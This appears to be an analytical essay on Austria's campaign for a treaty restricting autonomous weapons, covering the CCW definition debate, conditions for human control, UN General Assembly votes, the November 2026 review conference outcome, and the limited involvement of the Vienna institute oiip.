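Späth expects Ukraine to stop requiring a human to confirm each drone strike. Austria's Foreign Ministry wants a treaty restricting weapons that strike without such confirmation, and has pursued one in Geneva, New York and Vienna. There is little evidence that the oiip takes part in this campaign, even though it is a foreign-policy institute in Vienna.

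### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what an autonomous weapon system is, and the loitering munition shows why. This small aircraft carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and attacks their source on its own. The launch crew chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, also has a camera that lets an operator choose the target and call off the attack.

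The Harpy could be called autonomous or not, depending on which decisions one thinks matter most. A commander decided where to send it and what it should look for, but the machine decided which object to destroy and when. Governments care about the answer because a narrow definition of autonomous weapons would leave out weapons that armies already use, while a wide one could include air defences that shoot down missiles faster than a person can react.

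In September 2026 governments agreed for the first time on the wording of a definition of autonomous weapons. They did so in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The definition covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

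Aurel Sari considers this a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. He points out that an earlier draft used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, a different sensor may find the target each time, so nobody can list in advance the devices that make up the weapon. The word "capable" widens the definition further. A sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack, and governments might then have to review its legality as they do for new weapons.

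The word "capable" in the definition would seem to cover a loitering munition that can work with or without an operator, even when an operator is choosing the targets. Hardly any weapon would meet the definition if launching it already counted as an "intervention", and the wording alone doesn't settle whether it does.

### What human control would require

*Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) describes an online conference that Austria's Foreign Ministry hosted in September 2021, where some experts argued for starting from what people must do rather than from what the machine is. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, said that a group of willing states should start drafting and define human control through that work, rather than trying to define it before negotiating.

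Other speakers were more concrete. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said that users must be able to foresee what a weapon will do, manage its operation and trace its effects. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted limits on the targets, the length of an attack and where an army may use such a weapon, for instance only where there are no civilians. Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian Armed Forces' Military Academy said that software must let humans step in at any time.

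Boulanin's and Gisel's conditions would require the crew of a loitering munition to know what the weapon might mistake for a military radar, confine it to an area without civilians, have it stop searching after a fixed time and keep a record of what it did. The crew can do all of this before launch or after the attack. Reisner's condition is harder to meet, because stepping in requires a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. "Human control" can therefore mean limits set in advance or supervision during the attack, and a treaty that required supervision would rule out much of what Späth expects in Ukraine.

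### Austria's case, and the objections to it

Austria starts from the claim that existing law presupposes human decisions. International humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. Both duties require judgement, and a court can hold the person who exercised it responsible. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026), Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, describes the experts' draft as a translation of these principles, "which were written for humans", into autonomous warfare. Alexander Schallenberg, then foreign minister, made the case in moral terms in 2021, calling it unacceptable for an algorithm to make decisions about life and death.

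Opponents reply that existing law is enough, since it already forbids indiscriminate weapons, whether a person or a machine fires them. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a lawyer who spoke at the 2021 conference, argued that existing law also implicitly requires human control. Her argument helps the opponents almost as much as it helps Austria, because states could simply obey the duty they already have. She answered that armies still need detailed rules on how to carry out this duty. Gisel cited blinding laser weapons as an example of how new rules can bring clarity.

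The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and a treaty would probably add the most to existing law here. That law doesn't forbid using a machine to kill soldiers if it can reliably distinguish them from civilians, so banning the practice would require a new rule. Opponents of a treaty have a better case when it comes to munitions that attack radars far from any town.

Kmentt also argues that these weapons will affect countries that never build them. He expects manufacturers to sell them at fairly low prices, which would let them spread easily, including to armed groups. He fears an arms race in which states drop their safeguards to keep up. He concludes that all countries should have a say in the rules.

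But the states that matter most may not sign a treaty. Russia, the United States and Israel voted against Austria's 2025 resolution at the UN, and China abstained. Lex International, a Geneva-based funder that supports a treaty, also counts India among the main opponents of negotiations, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News.

Supporters of a treaty often point to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which Schallenberg cited in 2021 as good experiences of working with campaigners. However, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* has since mentioned reports that several countries intend to leave the landmine ban. Kmentt was one of the architects of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 74 states had joined by October 2025, none of them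 nuclear-armed.

The nuclear comparison is a little unfair to Austria, because few states can build a nuclear weapon but many could buy a cheap autonomous one. A treaty among those buyers would shrink the market, though it would do nothing to restrain Russia in Ukraine. This part of Austria's case is therefore stronger on the spread of the weapons than on an arms race between major powers.

Austria believes that binding rules would preserve accountability. Its 2025 resolution notes the UN Secretary-General's call for a legally binding instrument with two tiers, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Compliance would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because autonomy is largely a matter of software. Two drones may look identical even if only one needs an operator, and an army could remove that need with a software update after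 the inspectors had left.

Some rules of war don't depend on inspectors, and the CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system. If a treaty required armies to keep records of each attack, investigators could at least check some cases afterwards, although the army under investigation would hold the records. An army may also have its own reasons to keep its weapons under control, such as discipline and the safety of its troops. It is much less likely to give up a military advantage when it can't tell whether its rivals have done the same. Weak verification is therefore a bigger obstacle to preventing an arms race than to holding commanders responsible.

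### The talks in Geneva

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That is more than half of the parties, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot open negotiations.

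### The resolutions in New York

Austria opened a second route through the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and no single state can block a resolution. Kmentt's two main reasons are that many countries, particularly in South-East Asia, have not joined the CCW, and that its talks focus on humanitarian law and leave out human rights, the spread of the weapons and the effects on international security.

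In 2023 Austria and ten other countries introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. His August 2024 report drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, as Human Rights Watch (2024) noted. Resolution 79/62 of 2024 set up informal consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their text "with a view to future negotiations".

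Each resolution goes through two votes, first in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly, or plenary. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

All member states can vote at both stages, so the totals also depend on which of them attend. The fall from 164 to 152 in 2023 therefore doesn't mean that twelve governments changed their minds. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the higher plenary figure in 2024 to five countries, among them Botswana and Grenada. In 2026 a fourth resolution received 163 votes in the committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

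These majorities are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they seem, because the resolutions are not binding and the first three did not open negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups, complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the 2025 text was "a modest approach" and that it ordered no further consultations. Mild wording makes it easier for a doubtful government to vote yes. The United States' shift is more revealing than the majorities, since the country supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third.

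Austria's resolutions also cover only part of military AI. In 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5, and planned informal exchanges on it in Geneva. A more divisive resolution, on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9, with France and the United Kingdom among those against.

### The Vienna conference and the missed deadline

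On 29 and 30 April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna, "Humanity at the Crossroads", with more than 1,000 participants from 144 states. It was a larger successor to the online meeting of 2021. Austria issued a summary as chair, but the participants did not negotiate a text, and the summary did not commit any other government to anything.

The campaign was working to a 2026 deadline. In October 2023 the Secretary-General had called on states to conclude a binding agreement by then, as Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported. In his speech to a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security body, in April 2026, Kmentt repeated that the year was decisive and said that the Geneva group was "close to the finishing line". The law blog Opinio Juris published the speech in August, shortly before the experts' last session.

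He was right about the experts, who agreed on their text in September. At the CCW's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Campaigners also blamed the United States.

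Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The parties have an agreed text to work from, which they lacked a year earlier, but they still decide by consensus, so Russia can do the same again in 2028.

Austria could wait or join other willing states in negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could have stricter rules, but the main military powers would probably stay out of it.

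### How far the institute is involved

The oiip has received money from the Foreign Ministry, though not for arms control. The institute's 2024 annual report lists a ministry-funded "Dialogue Residency" that ran from November 2024 to May 2025. The oiip worked with members of Egypt's National Council for Human Rights on subjects including human rights training for law enforcement, conditions in detention and the handling of complaints. Johannes Späth, who later wrote the institute's paper on AI, was one of the project's two researchers.

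The Defence Ministry, which regularly funds the institute, doesn't lead the treaty campaign. Its work overlaps with that of the ministry that does, as Colonel Reisner's appearance at the 2021 conference shows. This overlap makes an indirect link between the institute and the campaign possible, but it isn't evidence of one.

The institute's personal links to the Foreign Ministry are closer. Besides its president, Wolfgang Petritsch, its board in 2024 included the former ambassadors Irene Giner-Reichl and Thomas Mayr-Harting. Former ambassadors know how the ministry works and whom to call there, but serving on the institute's board does not amount to working on the treaty.

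Of the institute's researchers, Heinz Gärtner has the most obviously relevant background, in arms control, but he stepped down as academic director in 2016, seven years before Austria's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Ralph Janik, an affiliated researcher in 2024, works on international law and armed conflict, which is close to the legal side of the dispute.

The institute's known papers cover related topics but not Austria's campaign on autonomous weapons. Loïc Simonet co-wrote a 2024 article on a White House arms-control initiative. A policy brief from August 2024 compares Israel's offensive in Gaza with the principles of humanitarian law, as part of an inquiry into whether the liberal international order is weakening. The 2024 report lists projects and papers on neutrality, extremism and hybrid threats under security politics, but none on autonomous weapons, although the Vienna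 conference took place that year. Späth's 2026 paper doesn't discuss the treaty either.

The institute's talk on targeted killing and its two discussions on AI also touched on related questions, but the treaty was not the announced subject of any of them. None of the eight speakers on the opening and international law panels at the Foreign Ministry's 2021 conference came from the institute. They were ministers, UN and ICRC officials, and specialists from research and campaign organisations.

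The institute could still contribute through second-track diplomacy. Between now and 2028, officials from countries on both sides could use unofficial talks to find out which limits Russia or the United States might accept. The oiip has some related experience. From 2023 to 2025, Simonet led its part in a project with eight other European think tanks on rebuilding Europe's security architecture. But that project dealt with the legacy of the Helsinki Accords, and there is no sign so far of a similar one on autonomous weapons.

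Two other Vienna organisations have worked on autonomous weapons, and both focus more on arms control and disarmament than the oiip does. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation specialises in arms control, mainly nuclear. An American research centre, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, runs it with the Foreign Ministry's support. The International Institute for Peace is more like the oiip, since it also holds public discussions on many areas of world politics, but its main concern is peace and disarmament. Gärtner has chaired its advisory board, bringing it some of the arms-control expertise once at the oiip. Because Vienna already has a specialised centre, the Foreign Ministry has had little need to ask a general institute for help with the treaty.
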